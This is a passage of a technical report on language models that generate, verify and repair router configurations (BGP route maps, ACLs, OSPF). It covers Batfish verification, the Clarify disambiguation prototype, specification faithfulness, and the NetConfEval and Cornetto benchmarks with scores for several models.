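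ip community-list standard FROM-R6 permit 104:1
!
route-map TO-R2 deny 10
 match community FROM-R3
 match community FROM-R4
 match community FROM-R5
 match community FROM-R6
route-map TO-R2 permit 20
```

A route that R1 learned from R3, with the single label 101:1, satisfies `match community FROM-R3` in stanza 10 because that list contains 101:1. The next line requires 102:1, which the route doesn't have. As Mondal and colleagues read the stanza, all four conditions must hold, so the route doesn't match and moves on to stanza 20, which has no conditions and permits everything. R1 sends the route to R2, and the provider behind R2 can now reach the provider behind R3.

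Written as logic, with c₃ to c₆ for the four conditions, the filter should drop a route if

c₃ ∨ c₄ ∨ c₅ ∨ c₆

and GPT-4's version drops it only if

c₃ ∧ c₄ ∧ c₅ ∧ c₆

R1 gives each route one label. A route would have all four only if a neighbour had attached the other three, so the filter normally blocks nothing.

Batfish found a route with 101:1 that the filter permits, but GPT-4 could not fix the filter when it received this counterexample. The likely reason is that the draft already seems to do what the prompt demands. It has a deny stanza, and the list containing 101:1 is in it. The counterexample includes the route and the wrong result but not the step that went wrong, which is that stanza 10 failed to match because of the three other lines. Mondal and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 did not understand the difference between several conditions in one stanza and the same conditions in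 separate stanzas. They tried to teach it with an example in the standing instructions, and that failed too. It made the repair when a person told it to put each match in its own stanza:

```
route-map TO-R2 deny 10
 match community FROM-R3
route-map TO-R2 deny 20
 match community FROM-R4
route-map TO-R2 deny 30
 match community FROM-R5
route-map TO-R2 deny 40
 match community FROM-R6
route-map TO-R2 permit 50
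```

The route with 101:1 now matches stanza 10 and goes no further.

### What a Cisco router does with the same lines

Cisco's guide to route maps supports the paper's reading. According to the guide, every match command in a stanza must succeed, but a command that lists several objects succeeds if any one of them matches. Engineers who have typed such lines into routers report that the routers behave differently.

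Azimov, in *route-map and or logical algorithm*, asked on Cisco's user forum about a stanza with two `match ip address` lines. Peter Paluch, a Cisco employee, answered that the router silently merges repeated match lines of the same type into one, turning AND into OR. When another user objected, quoting Cisco's documentation, Paluch replied that he had once made the same mistake, and that AND works only between conditions of different types, such as an address and a community. Terry, in *Route-maps & multiple match conditions*, a post to a mailing list for network operators, describes the same merging with communities. Terry entered `match community X` and `match community Y` on separate lines, found `match community X Y` in the running configuration, and saw behaviour that looked like OR.

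If a router did this, the conditions in stanza 10 would become `match community FROM-R3 FROM-R4 FROM-R5 FROM-R6`, and the stanza would drop every route with any of the four labels, as the policy requires. GPT-4's draft would then be correct in practice, and Batfish's counterexample would describe something the router doesn't do. This seems probable but is unproven, since neither post names a software version and Mondal and colleagues checked the draft in Batfish, not on a router. Cisco's current edition of the guide, revised in July 2026, also warns that command support varies by platform and release.

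The repaired filter works under either reading, so the mismatch only caused some unnecessary prompts in this case. It could do harm in the opposite case. Terry wanted AND, to pick out routes with both labels. A verifier that reads the two lines as AND would approve a permit stanza written this way, but a router that merges the lines would accept routes with only one of the labels.

### The work of writing local rules

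The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from better feedback, because the local prompts also gave GPT-4 a strategy that network engineers already use. In the whole-network version, it had to invent one. Mondal and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to decide each router's role and describe it to the model. Tang and colleagues point out that routers with the same role can usually share a rule. For the cloud provider's network, they started with rough rules. As Lightyear returned counterexamples, they had short conversations with the operators about which ones were real errors, then refined the rules.

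For a network that already works, a program can derive the local rules. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Network Verification via Localized Subspecification*, present SpecLens, which takes a verified configuration and computes what each line must satisfy for the property to keep holding while the other lines stay the same. One of their examples is a policy that keeps private prefixes within 10.0.0.0/16 from leaving the network. The filter uses a prefix list with a line of the form `permit p ge l`, and the requirement on that line is

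10.0.0.0/16 ⊆ Addr(p) and l ≤ 16

An engineer who wrote 10.0.0.0/8 for p would pass verification, but the requirement shows that the line blocks far more than it has to.

In a study with 15 professional operators and 8 graduate students, these requirements raised accuracy by 52% and reduced time by 23%. One professional asked an AI assistant about a line in a route map. The assistant explained the line correctly but missed its effect further along, and the operator approved an unsafe change.

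SpecLens guarantees that a single edit within the stated requirement preserves the property, to the extent that the underlying verifier models the network correctly. Two edits that are each safe alone can break the property together, so simultaneous changes need a joint requirement. SpecLens rejects some harmless edits because it preserves the network's current routes, even when other routes would satisfy the property equally well. It also needs a correct starting configuration, which the designers of the star did not have.

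### Leaving the values to a solver

Another approach is to have the language model write less of the configuration. Before language models, researchers had built formal synthesizers, programs that compute settings to satisfy a formal specification and insert them into templates. An engineer has to write both the specification and the templates. *CEGS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) automates that work with learned components. A graph neural network, a type of model that takes a graph such as a network's topology as input, finds a relevant example in the device manuals, and a second one adapts the example to the operator's topology. A language model then translates the request into the formal specification and the templates, and a formal synthesizer computes the missing values.

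CEGS produced correct configurations for a network of 1,094 devices without human involvement. The best earlier synthesizer based on a language model took more than 30 times as long on average, even with help from human experts.

A small OSPF example from Liu, Tan and colleagues, in *ChatGosen*, shows what the solver contributes. Suppose traffic from B to E should go through C rather than D. The link costs w must satisfy

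w(B,C) + w(C,E) < w(B,D) + w(D,E)

A solver can assign a cost of 1 to each of the two links through C and 2 to each of the two through D, which gives 2 < 4. In a real network, many such inequalities share the same links, and a language model that generates the costs one by one can satisfy one request and break another. In ChatGosen, the language model outputs only which links need a cost, and a conventional program computes the numbers.

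Its developers tested this division of labour on real network layouts with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They ran the resulting configurations in a simulator and measured what share of the intended forwarding paths appeared.

| Routers | Simultaneous requests | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with the solver, no structured task list | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 23% | 87% | 100% |
| 32 | 2 | 14% | 72% | 95% |
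| 64 | 3 | 11% | 46% | 89% |

The solver accounts for most of the gain in the smallest network. In the largest, the structured task list that GPT-4o must fill in before the solver runs matters at least as much. The number of requests rises with the number of routers, so their effects can't be separated in the table, but with a single request the full system was correct even on 64 routers. The score counts only the intended paths that are present, so it would not fall if a configuration broke a policy like no-transit by allowing an unwanted path between two providers.

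Most of the full system's failures came from errors in GPT-4o's list of tasks. When given several requests at once, the model left tasks out, added unnecessary ones, or attached a value to the wrong device. The solver cannot make up for a missing task, because it computes values only for the tasks on the list.

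## Where the specification comes from when the request is ambiguous

Like ChatGosen's solver, a verifier works only with what the specification contains. If the specification is based on a misreading of the request, a draft with the same misreading passes verification.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example from programming. Someone asks for a program that sorts a list, and the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input. The paper's test set includes 182 cases in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, in which the specification does not match the English description. All 182 pass verification. They were chosen to pass, so they show that such mismatches can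 get past a verifier but don't measure how often this happens.

Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can settle whether a specification is right. For example, a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could be specified in two valid ways. One keeps a single copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4. The other drops every number that appears more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4.

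A program can mine the specification for a working network from its current behaviour, but a change request describes something the network doesn't do yet. Such requests also tend to leave out the order of the rules, which every route map and ACL needs. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) names overlapping rules and priority conflicts as the most common source of this kind of ambiguity.

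### One stanza and its specification

*Tackling Ambiguity in User Intent for LLM-based Network Configuration Synthesis* (Mondal, Bjørner and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype called Clarify. The user asks for one new rule at a time, and a language model writes it without seeing the existing rules. A separate program, the disambiguator, then asks the user questions to find out where the rule belongs.

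Their example starts from a route map called ISP_OUT. With descriptive names for its lists, it looks like this:

```
ip prefix-list BLOCKED seq 10 permit 10.0.0.0/8 le 24
ip prefix-list BLOCKED seq 20 permit 20.0.0.0/16 le 32
ip prefix-list BLOCKED seq 30 permit 1.0.0.0/20 ge 24
ip as-path access-list FROM-AS32 permit _32$
!
route-map ISP_OUT deny 10
 match as-path FROM-AS32
route-map ISP_OUT deny 20
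 match ip address prefix-list BLOCKED
route-map ISP_OUT permit 30
 match local-preference 300
```

Stanza 10 rejects routes that originate in autonomous system 32. Stanza 20 rejects the prefixes on the BLOCKED list, and stanza 30 permits routes with a local preference of 300. The router rejects everything else by default.

The user wants to permit routes inside 100.0.0.0/16 that have a prefix length of at most 23 and the label 300:3, and to set their metric to 55. The request is in plain English and doesn't mention ISP_OUT. GPT-4 first classifies it as a request for a route map or an ACL, and Clarify adds instructions and worked examples for that type. GPT-4 then writes the stanza:

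```
ip community-list expanded LABEL-300-3 permit _300:3_
ip prefix-list NET-100 permit 100.0.0.0/16 le 23
!
route-map NEW permit 10
 match community LABEL-300-3
 match ip address prefix-list NET-100
 set metric 55
```

In a separate call, GPT-4 turns the request into a specification in JSON, a common text format for structured data in which the order of the entries doesn't matter:

```
{ "prefix": ["100.0.0.0/16:16-23"],
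  "permit": true,
  "set": { "metric": 55 },
  "community": "/_300:3_/" }
```

The numbers 16-23 are the allowed prefix lengths. The user reads the specification to check that it matches the request. Mondal and colleagues consider this check easy for a single stanza.

Batfish then compares the stanza with the specification. For route maps it uses the searchRoutePolicies query, which can restrict both the routes that enter a route map and those that come out. Batfish can therefore search for a route that fits the specification but that the stanza rejects, and separately for a route that comes out with a metric other than 55. It also has to search for permitted routes that the specification does not cover, because otherwise a stanza that permitted every route and set its metric to 55 would pass. When Batfish finds a mismatch, GPT-4 receives feedback and tries again. After a set number of failures,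 the user has to start over or supply more information.

### The same stanza in four places

The finished stanza can go in four places in ISP_OUT: at the top, after stanza 10, after stanza 20 or at the bottom. The request gives no reason to prefer any of them.

Clarify's disambiguator uses compareRoutePolicies, a Batfish query that finds routes that two route maps treat differently. Given one copy of ISP_OUT with the new stanza at the top and another with it at the bottom, Batfish finds a route for 100.0.0.0/16 that has the label 300:3 and originates in autonomous system 32. With the new stanza at the top, the router permits this route and sets its metric to 55, but with the stanza at the bottom, stanza 10 matches first and the router rejects the route. Clarify shows the user the route with both outcomes and asks which one is right, so the user can answer without thinking about stanza numbers.

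The table works out what happens in each of the four places to routes that match the new stanza.

| Place of the new stanza | Route from autonomous system 32 | Route from elsewhere with local preference 300 | Any other matching route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Permit, metric 55 | Permit, metric 55 | Permit, metric 55 |
| After stanza 10 | Reject | Permit, metric 55 | Permit, metric 55 |
| After stanza 20 | Reject | Permit, metric 55 | Permit, metric 55 |
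| Bottom | Reject | Permit, metric unchanged | Permit, metric 55 |

The two middle rows are the same because no prefix on the BLOCKED list lies inside 100.0.0.0/16. The four places therefore produce three different behaviours.

The Clarify prototype can insert a stanza only at the top or the bottom. If the user answers that the router should reject the route from autonomous system 32, the new stanza goes at the bottom. Routes with a local preference of 300 then keep their old metric, although the request was to set it to 55. A complete version of Clarify would also ask the user about one of those routes.

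### What a single insertion can change

Mondal and colleagues define precisely which changes a single new rule can make. Let M(r) be the rule that handles a route or packet r, meaning the first rule in the list that matches r. Let S* be the new rule, and let M′(r) be the rule that should handle r after the change. M′ must satisfy three conditions for all r and r′.

M′(r) = M(r) or M′(r) = S*

Every route stays with its old rule or moves to the new one.

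M′(r) = S* ⇒ matches(r, S*)

The new rule handles only routes that it matches.

matches(r, S*) ∧ matches(r′, S*) ∧ M′(r) = M(r) ∧ M′(r′) = S* ⇒ M(r) < M(r′)

The sign < means "comes earlier in the list". Suppose r and r′ both match the new rule, and the user wants r to keep its old rule and r′ to move to the new one. Then the old rule for r must come before the old rule for r′, so that the new rule fits between them.

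The paper prints ≤ in this last formula, but both its explanation in words and the logic require <. In the example, two routes from autonomous system 32 can both match the new stanza, and stanza 10 currently handles both. With ≤, the formula would allow the user to permit one and reject the other, which no placement of the new stanza can do.

The ordering condition also rules out some reasonable requests. A user of ISP_OUT might want to permit the route from autonomous system 32 with a metric of 55, but leave the metric unchanged on routes with a local preference of 300. The new stanza would have to come before stanza 10 and after stanza 30, which is impossible because stanza 10 comes first. The user would need to ask for a narrower stanza or for two stanzas.

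### Seven questions for a hundred rules

To place the new rule, the algorithm first collects the existing rules that overlap with it, meaning at least one route or packet matches both. The other rules can't affect the result. In ISP_OUT, this leaves stanzas 10 and 30.

It then takes the middle rule of this shorter list and shows the user an example that the middle rule and the new rule would handle differently. If the user wants the new rule to handle the example, the new rule has to go before the middle rule, and otherwise after it. The answer eliminates about half of the possible places, and the algorithm repeats the step with the rest.

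A list of n overlapping rules leaves n + 1 places for the new one. Since k questions with two possible answers can distinguish at most 2ᵏ places, 100 overlapping rules, with 101 places, need at most seven questions:

2⁶ = 64 < 101 ≤ 128 = 2⁷

In the worst case, seven questions reduce the number of remaining places from 101 to 51, 26, 13, 7, 4, 2 and finally 1. Going through the rules one at a time could take 100 questions.

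Each answer matters a great deal because the search asks so few questions. One mistaken answer eliminates the correct place for the new stanza, and no later question will bring it back. The search also doesn't detect when a user's wishes break the ordering condition. For example, a user may want the route from autonomous system 32 permitted but the metric left alone on routes with a local preference of 300. If the algorithm asks about the route from autonomous system 32 first, the answer puts the new stanza at the top. The search then ends, and the metric on the other routes changes without the user being asked about it.

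The algorithm treats places that give the same behavior as interchangeable, but the choice between them can matter when users add more rules later. Suppose it puts the stanza for 300:3 directly after stanza 10, where it behaves the same as it would after stanza 20. The user then asks for a stanza that permits all routes with the label 400:4. The new stanza should not unblock any prefix on the BLOCKED list, so it must come after stanza 20. But it should also take precedence over the 300:3 stanza when a route has both labels, so it must come before that stanza, which is already ahead of stanza 20. No place meets both requirements, although one would have existed if the 300:3 stanza had gone after stanza 20.

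Mondal and colleagues acknowledge that successive insertions can fail this way. Moving the earlier stanza would solve the problem in the example, but Clarify cannot modify or delete existing rules. This limit also matters for outages like those at Cloudflare and Rogers, which both began when someone removed a line or filter. Clarify would not have prompted the user about either change.

### How often rules overlap

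The order of rules matters only when they overlap, so Clarify helps many operators only if overlaps are common in real networks. Mondal and colleagues therefore extended Batfish to count overlaps in a large cloud provider's wide-area network and a university's campus network.

| Network | Type of list | Number examined | With at least one overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | ACLs | 237 | 69 (29%) |
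| Cloud | Routing policies | 800 | 140 (17.5%) |
| Campus | ACLs | 11,088 | 37.7% |
| Campus | Route maps | 169 | 2 (1.2%) |

"Overlap" means something different for each type of list. Two ACL rules overlap if some packet matches both and one rule permits it while the other denies it. Two route-map stanzas overlap if some route matches both, whatever the stanzas do with it. Mondal and colleagues ignored the stanzas' actions because a stanza can pass a route on to further stanzas or to other route maps, which makes its final effect hard to determine. The counts for route maps are therefore upper bounds on the number with real conflicts. For example, one of the two campus route maps had three overlapping pairs of stanzas, only two of which conflicted.

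In the cloud network, 48 of the 69 ACLs had more than 20 overlapping pairs of rules, and one that filters traffic from an outside network had over 100. Some of the campus overlaps are harmless, because engineers often write an exception followed by a general rule, such as a line that permits traffic between two machines and a final line that denies everything. These two lines count as an overlap, though anyone who adds another exception knows that it belongs above the final line. Without the pairs in which one rule covers everything the other does, the share of campus ACLs with overlaps falls from 37.7% to about 18.6%.

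The cloud figures also have gaps. Batfish could not parse some vendors' configurations, so the counts cover only part of that network, and some of the 237 ACLs may come from the same template. The cloud provider also tends to apply several route maps in sequence to the same neighbour, so a new stanza can conflict with one in a different route map.

I think these numbers are good evidence that order matters in many ACLs. They are weaker evidence about route maps, which the paper's example and experiment cover, because the campus had almost no overlapping route maps.

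### A test on three routers

To test Clarify, Mondal and colleagues designed a small network with two border routers, R1 and R2, which connect to internet providers, and a router M for the management network. They set five policies, including that the two providers must not reach each other through the network and that M should prefer R1 for traffic to a particular service in the data centre. They translated the policies into local rules for each router, as in the star network, and then built the route maps from scratch, one stanza at a time.

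| Router | Route maps | Calls to the language model | Questions to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| R1 | 5 | 12 | 6 |
| R2 | 5 | 12 | 6 |

GPT-4 wrote every stanza correctly on the first attempt. In the 2023 experiment, it had put four conditions into one stanza and could not repair the mistake without a person's help. The later task was easier because each request described a single stanza and came with similar worked examples. Because GPT-4 made no errors, the experiment did not test the feedback loop.

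The user only had to write the requests, check the specifications and answer the 17 questions. Seventeen questions is a modest number, but the route maps had only a few stanzas each. The experiment did not include operators, and it did not measure how often someone without Clarify would have put a stanza in the wrong place. Mondal and colleagues call their work "only a toy demonstration". Besides the two insertion points and the missing support for edits and deletions, they point out that Clarify cannot insert entries into prefix lists, community lists or lists of autonomous-system paths, where order can also cause conflicts.

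### Why a symbolic tool finds the ambiguity

Mondal and colleagues prefer to have a symbolic tool compare the possible placements and ask the user about them, though a language model could do this too. They prefer the tool because there is no English left to interpret at this stage. The inputs are complete route maps with an exact meaning, and the goal, finding a route that two of them treat differently, is equally exact. The researchers use the language model to turn English into a stanza, which they think it does better than any other technology. They did not compare the two options experimentally.

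The same reasoning applies to ACLs. Batfish's *Differential Questions* documents a query called Compare Filters, which takes two versions of an ACL and returns pairs of lines, one from each version, that match the same packets but treat them differently. In the documentation's example, a line in one version permits web traffic between two groups of addresses, and a line in the other denies all TCP traffic.

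Other researchers look for ambiguity in the language model's own output. Alsamarneh and Alhussein (2026), in *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation*, give a model the same request K times and measure how much the answers vary. If p(c) is the share of answers that consist of configuration c, the uncertainty is

U = −Σ p(c) log p(c) / log K

U is 0 if all K answers are identical and 1 if they are all different. They tested the method on Juniper switch commands, using Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model they had trained for the task. Given only the request, the model produced answers that matched the reference exactly about 20% of the time. Higher uncertainty was only loosely associated with more errors, with rank correlations between −0.25 and −0.40 for K = 30 in most settings. The model was also far too confident in those settings, with an average gap of more than 50 percentage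 points between confidence and accuracy.

A larger model would probably do better, but a model of any size could repeat the same misreading in all 30 answers, in which case U is 0 and the method reports full confidence. Clarify's comparison starts from the places where the stanza could go, so it doesn't depend on what the model happens to produce.

However, the uncertainty method can find ambiguities that Clarify's questions do not cover. One test request is for live traffic statistics on the port that serves the uplink to the core switch, but it does not identify the port. Clarify's questions are about the order of rules, so the answers would not supply the missing port. Alsamarneh and Alhussein found that the model tended to be less certain about a command's values when the request left values out, and about its keywords when the request described the task unclearly. An operator could use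 this difference to decide whether to add a value or reword the request. In Clarify, the user has to notice such problems in the JSON specification.

### When the stanza and the specification share a mistake

In Clarify, GPT-4 writes both the stanza and the specification. If it misreads the request the same way both times, Batfish will find that the stanza and specification agree.

The July 2025 version of *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) prints the request to GPT-4 without a limit on prefix length, but the stanza and the JSON specification both contain a limit of 23. This is most likely a slip in the printed request, because the surrounding text mentions the limit and the November version includes it in the request. But if GPT-4 did receive the request as printed, it added the same unrequested condition to both outputs, and Batfish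 would have detected no mismatch between them. Only a person who compared the specification with the request could have caught the error.

Experiments on ordinary programs show a related danger with newer models. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, collected 903 incorrect C programs that people had submitted to programming contests. They gave a language model each program and the English description of its task, without revealing that the program was wrong, and asked for a formal specification. A specification that follows the description should make the program fail verification.

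Wang and colleagues tested three models, including GPT-5.5. For each model, they could classify the specification as faithful to the description for only about a quarter of the programs. This probably understates GPT-5.5's performance, since their method could not classify 303 of its specifications. With GPT-5.5's specifications, 33 incorrect programs passed verification. In 6 of these cases the specification was too weak to expose the error, and in the other 27 it described what the faulty program did instead of what the task required. The exact split is uncertain because Wang and colleagues sorted the specifications with an automatic test that agreed only moderately with human judgement, but the other two models also described the faulty program's behaviour more often than they wrote weak specifications.

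Those models could see the faulty program while they wrote the specification. In Clarify, GPT-4 writes the specification from the request rather than the stanza, which avoids copying the stanza's mistakes. This does not help when the request is easy to misread. Prefix lengths are a likely example, because in the translation experiment GPT-4 usually dropped "ge 24" even when it was given the original Cisco file. A request to permit "100.0.0.0/16" could mean only that prefix or every prefix inside it, and a model that always assumes the first meaning will use it in both the stanza and the specification.

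The safeguard is therefore the user's check of the specification, which works only if the specification doesn't change afterwards. If the loop resolved a mismatch by rewriting the specification to fit the stanza, the user's check would no longer apply.

Mondal and colleagues did not measure how reliably people check the specification. Zhang and colleagues' study of professional operators and students offers some indirect evidence. Participants judged whether proposed edits to a configuration were safe, with or without an explanation of what each line had to satisfy. The explanations clearly improved accuracy on configurations of 289 lines with 89 prefixes. On configurations of 117 lines with 8 prefixes, the improvement was too small to rule out chance. Participants without explanations often made mistakes when they had to trace an address through a long prefix list. A four-line specification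 should be much easier to check, but a request covering 50 prefixes would also produce a long list in the JSON.

Concrete examples can help people more than formal text. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that has a language model write several candidate programs and then asks the user about inputs for which their outputs differ. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of correct judgements about AI-written code from 40% to 84%. Clarify's questions about placement work the same way, but its check of the specification does not include examples. Batfish could supply some, such as two prefixes inside 100.0.0.0/16, a /23 that the stanza permits and a /24 that it does not. TiCoder's approach alone would not expose a misreading shared by all the candidates, because they would give the same outputs.

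Another option is to translate the specification back into English. Amster and colleagues have a model that has never seen the request explain what the specification guarantees, and a second model compares that explanation with the request. The first model must not see the request because a model that has just read it tends to interpret the specification as matching it. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw the request and the specification together, it disputed 20% of the correct Dafny specifications and missed a quarter of the mismatches created for the benchmark by altering the English description.

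Back-translation raised the average of the model's detection rates for correct and incorrect specifications from 84.0% to 93.1% on the Dafny examples. Part of the gain came from better instructions, which alone raised the single-step method to 88.9%. With the strongest model, the advantage over the well-instructed single step almost disappeared when the comparing model was also given the specification. For Clarify, the translation might read "permits routes inside 100.0.0.0/16 with lengths from 16 to 23", which an operator can compare with the request without knowing the JSON format. But Amster and colleagues had a model make the comparison, so their results don't show whether operators would catch more mistakes this way.

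## How often models repair a network without feedback

The experiments by Mondal and colleagues show which mistakes a verifier can help correct, but one or two runs are too few to measure how often a language model makes them. To measure that, researchers give a model many tasks and use a verifier only to grade its first answer to each.

### Why matching text is a poor test

Wang, Scazzariello and colleagues (2024) built *NetConfEval*, an early benchmark with four tasks: turning English requirements into a formal specification, turning English requirements into function calls, writing Python code that computes routes, and writing router configurations. They tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Meta's CodeLlama models, though not every model on every task.

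The study's main finding was that GPT-4 models could translate requirements very accurately. GPT-4-Turbo translated 20 at a time without a mistake. However, a script had generated the English sentences from templates, so they had little of the ambiguity of real requests. GPT-4 also found direct contradictions, but it usually missed less obvious ones, such as when one requirement sent traffic for a host through switch s2 and another prevented s2 from reaching that host. GPT-4-Turbo could not work out shortest paths itself in a network of ten devices, but it could write a program that did.

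Wang, Scazzariello and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write short configurations, about ten lines per device. They ran it five times on each network and loaded the results into FRRouting. When the prompt included FRRouting's entire manual, only one of five runs loaded without errors on one OSPF network and three of five on another. The model did much better when it first chose the relevant section from the table of contents. They scored only the runs that loaded, by how similar the model's text was to a reference configuration.

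Politis gives an example of what is wrong with such scores. A Cisco router has four interfaces, all with addresses that begin with 195.251, and this line switches on OSPF for all of them:

```
network 195.251.0.0 0.0.255.255 area 0
```

Four separate lines, one per interface, have the same effect as the line above, but the similarity between the two versions is only about 0.55 on a scale where 1 means identical. A high similarity score for a wrong configuration is more dangerous. If the last character of the line above is 1 instead of 0, 37 of its 38 characters still match, but the router puts its links in a different OSPF area and cannot exchange routes with neighbours that use area 0.

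Later tests therefore measure what a configuration does. Some run it on emulated routers, as in *NetConfArena* (2026), and others simulate it. In the October 2026 study of six routers described earlier, Politis compared the prefixes in each router's routing table with those in a reference table. If P is the set of prefixes the router should learn and Q is the set it does learn, the score is the Jaccard index:

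J = |P ∩ Q| / |P ∪ Q|

A router that learned only two of its six prefixes, as four of them did with Gemini 3 Flash's answer, scores 2/6 ≈ 0.33.

Politis simplified the formula to |Q| / |P| by assuming that the models' configurations add no unwanted prefixes. A larger study could not safely assume this, because a router that lost one of its six prefixes and learned an unwanted one would score 6/6 = 1 instead of 5/7 ≈ 0.71. Even the full index does not account for the path that traffic takes.

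### How Cornetto breaks a network

The largest test of this kind is Cornetto, a benchmark from ETH Zurich that Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues published in April 2026 in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*. It consists of 231 broken networks for a model to repair, each with 20 to 754 routers.

Operators keep their configurations secret, so Protogeros and colleagues generated their own. They took the layouts of real networks from a public collection and planned the protocols, addresses and neighbours for each one. A program then wrote configurations from each plan, including everything the chosen features depend on, such as the route maps that BGP neighbours refer to. To break a network, they applied one or more faults to the plan and generated the files again. They used Batfish to confirm that the faults changed how the network forwards traffic.

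The library has 27 types of fault, based on past outages, protocol standards and troubleshooting manuals. Several resemble errors from earlier in this report:

| Fault | Effect |
|---|---|
| Remove the export route map for an outside neighbour | Internal routes leak to that neighbour |
| Remove a permit line from a prefix list | The router blocks routes it used to accept |
| Lower the local preference in an import policy | Traffic leaves through a different exit |
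| Stop passing BGP routes into OSPF | Internal routers lose their routes to outside networks |
| Set an extreme OSPF cost on a link | Traffic avoids the link |
| Deny all traffic at the top of an ACL | Packets are dropped before any permit line |

Faults can hide or worsen each other's symptoms, so Protogeros and colleagues also wanted to test combinations. The 27 types form 351 pairs. They picked sets of two to eight faults until every feasible pair had appeared together at least once, which took 50 sets. They then added each fault on its own and applied every set to a small, a medium and a large network:

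(50 + 27) × 3 = 231

The average network has about 16,100 lines of configuration, and the faults change about 50 of them, or less than half a percent. In the worst case, these faults change half of the network's forwarding properties.

The model receives the network's layout, the broken configurations and a list of failing properties. In 98% of cases all the files fit into the prompt. The model has to describe the faults, name the routers that need changes, and write each edit as existing text with its replacement. It gets a second attempt only if a program cannot read its answer, and it gets no feedback on whether the repair worked. In one respect this is easier than an operator's job, because the list of failing properties is complete and correct.

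### A specification mined from the correct network

Batfish can check a repair only against a specification. Protogeros and colleagues obtain one by listing what the correct network does. Batfish computes its forwarding behaviour, and an algorithm from a tool called Config2Spec extracts every property of four types:

- Traffic from router r can reach prefix p.
- Traffic from r cannot reach p.
- Traffic from r to p always passes through router w.
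- Traffic from r to p is divided among n paths.

An average network in Cornetto has about 12,700 of these properties and the largest has 598,000, too many for anyone to write by hand. In *Config2Spec* (2021), a blog post for APNIC, the internet address registry of the Asia-Pacific region, Rüdiger Birkner describes the difficulty of writing specifications by hand as a major barrier to the use of verifiers. He also warns that a specification mined from a configuration captures the network's actual behaviour, not its operator's intent, so it includes any mistakes in the configuration.

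This is not a problem in Cornetto, where the original network is correct by definition, but it does make the marking strict. A repair that reconnects two places over a different path can fail some of the path properties, even if an operator would be happy with it.

A more serious limitation is that Cornetto tests each network only with its normal links working. Birkner, Drachsler-Cohen and colleagues (2020) designed the original tool, *Config2Spec*, to find properties that still hold when links fail. It computes the forwarding behaviour for a few combinations of failed links and discards every property that doesn't hold in all of them. A verifier then checks the remaining properties against all the failures the user wants to cover.

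In one of their examples, a network has five routers and seven links, and an ACL on router 5 drops packets for prefix p1 if they leave on the link to router 2. When every link is up, traffic for p1 takes that link, so router 5 cannot reach p1. If that link or the one between routers 1 and 2 fails, the traffic takes another route, avoids the ACL and arrives. Router 5 is therefore isolated from p1 in six of the eight cases with at most one failed link. Config2Spec leaves this isolation out of the specification because it does not hold in all eight cases, but Cornetto's method would include it because it holds when no link has failed.

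A repair can therefore receive a full score in Cornetto and still leave a network that breaks when the next link fails. Protogeros and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their results as an upper bound. They consider it premature to test more network states because models already struggle with one.

### Fix score and regression rate

Suppose a repair restores F of the broken properties, leaves U of them broken, and breaks R properties that held before. Cornetto's two main measures are:

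fix score = F / (F + U + R)

regression rate = R / (F + U + R)

For example, if 100 properties are broken and a repair restores 80 of them but breaks 25 others, then F = 80, U = 20 and R = 25. The fix score is 80/125 = 64%, and the regression rate is 25/125 = 20%. The remaining 16% are the properties that stayed broken. A network counts as fully repaired only if the fix score is 100%, which requires both U and R to be zero.

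The regression rate compares the number of properties a repair breaks with the number that were violated at the start, not with the number that were intact. In the example, the rate is 20%, but if the network had 12,700 properties, 12,600 of them were intact and the repair broke about 0.2% of those. A low rate alone doesn't show that a model repairs networks well, because a model that changes nothing has a regression rate of zero.

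### Results for nine models

Protogeros and colleagues tested eight proprietary models and one small open model, GPT-OSS-20B. The fix scores and regression rates in the table are averages over the benchmark.

| Model | Fix score | Regression rate | Fully repaired | Cost per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.8% | 8.6% | 25.5% | $0.16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4% | 11.3% | 24.2% | $0.04 |
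| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.2% | 13.9% | 18.6% | $0.18 |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.4% | 5.3% | 22.9% | $0.11 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 44.2% | 3.5% | 24.3% | $0.42 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 37.2% | 5.4% | 17.3% | $0.28 |
| GPT-5 mini | 33.9% | 12.8% | 16.9% | $0.02 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.5% | 4.9% | probably 3% | $0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.7% | 2.0% | probably 1% | not given |

The paper reports the last two success rates as 0.03 and 0.01. These are most likely fractions, meaning 3% and 1%. They cannot be percentages, because repairing just one of the 231 networks would give a rate of 0.43%.

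The best model, GPT-5.2, fully repaired about 59 of the 231 networks. It left at least one property broken in the other three-quarters, and its changes sometimes broke properties that had held before.

Claude 4.5 Opus restored far fewer properties than GPT-5.2 but also broke fewer. Judging by the averages, Claude caused about 8 new failures for every 100 properties it restored, and GPT-5.2 caused about 15. The two models fully repaired almost the same number of networks, so much of GPT-5.2's lead in fix score came from partial repairs. The value of a partial repair depends on what it breaks, but the score counts every property equally. Losing a hospital's connection would count no more than changing how traffic is divided between two links.

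The ranking at the top is not very firm either. GPT-5.2 fully repaired only about six more networks than GPT-5.1, which came fourth, and a different sample of faults could easily reverse their order. The gap between these models and the bottom two, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-OSS-20B, is far too large to be reversed that way. Those two have low regression rates, but on average they broke slightly more than they fixed.

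### Large networks and partial repairs

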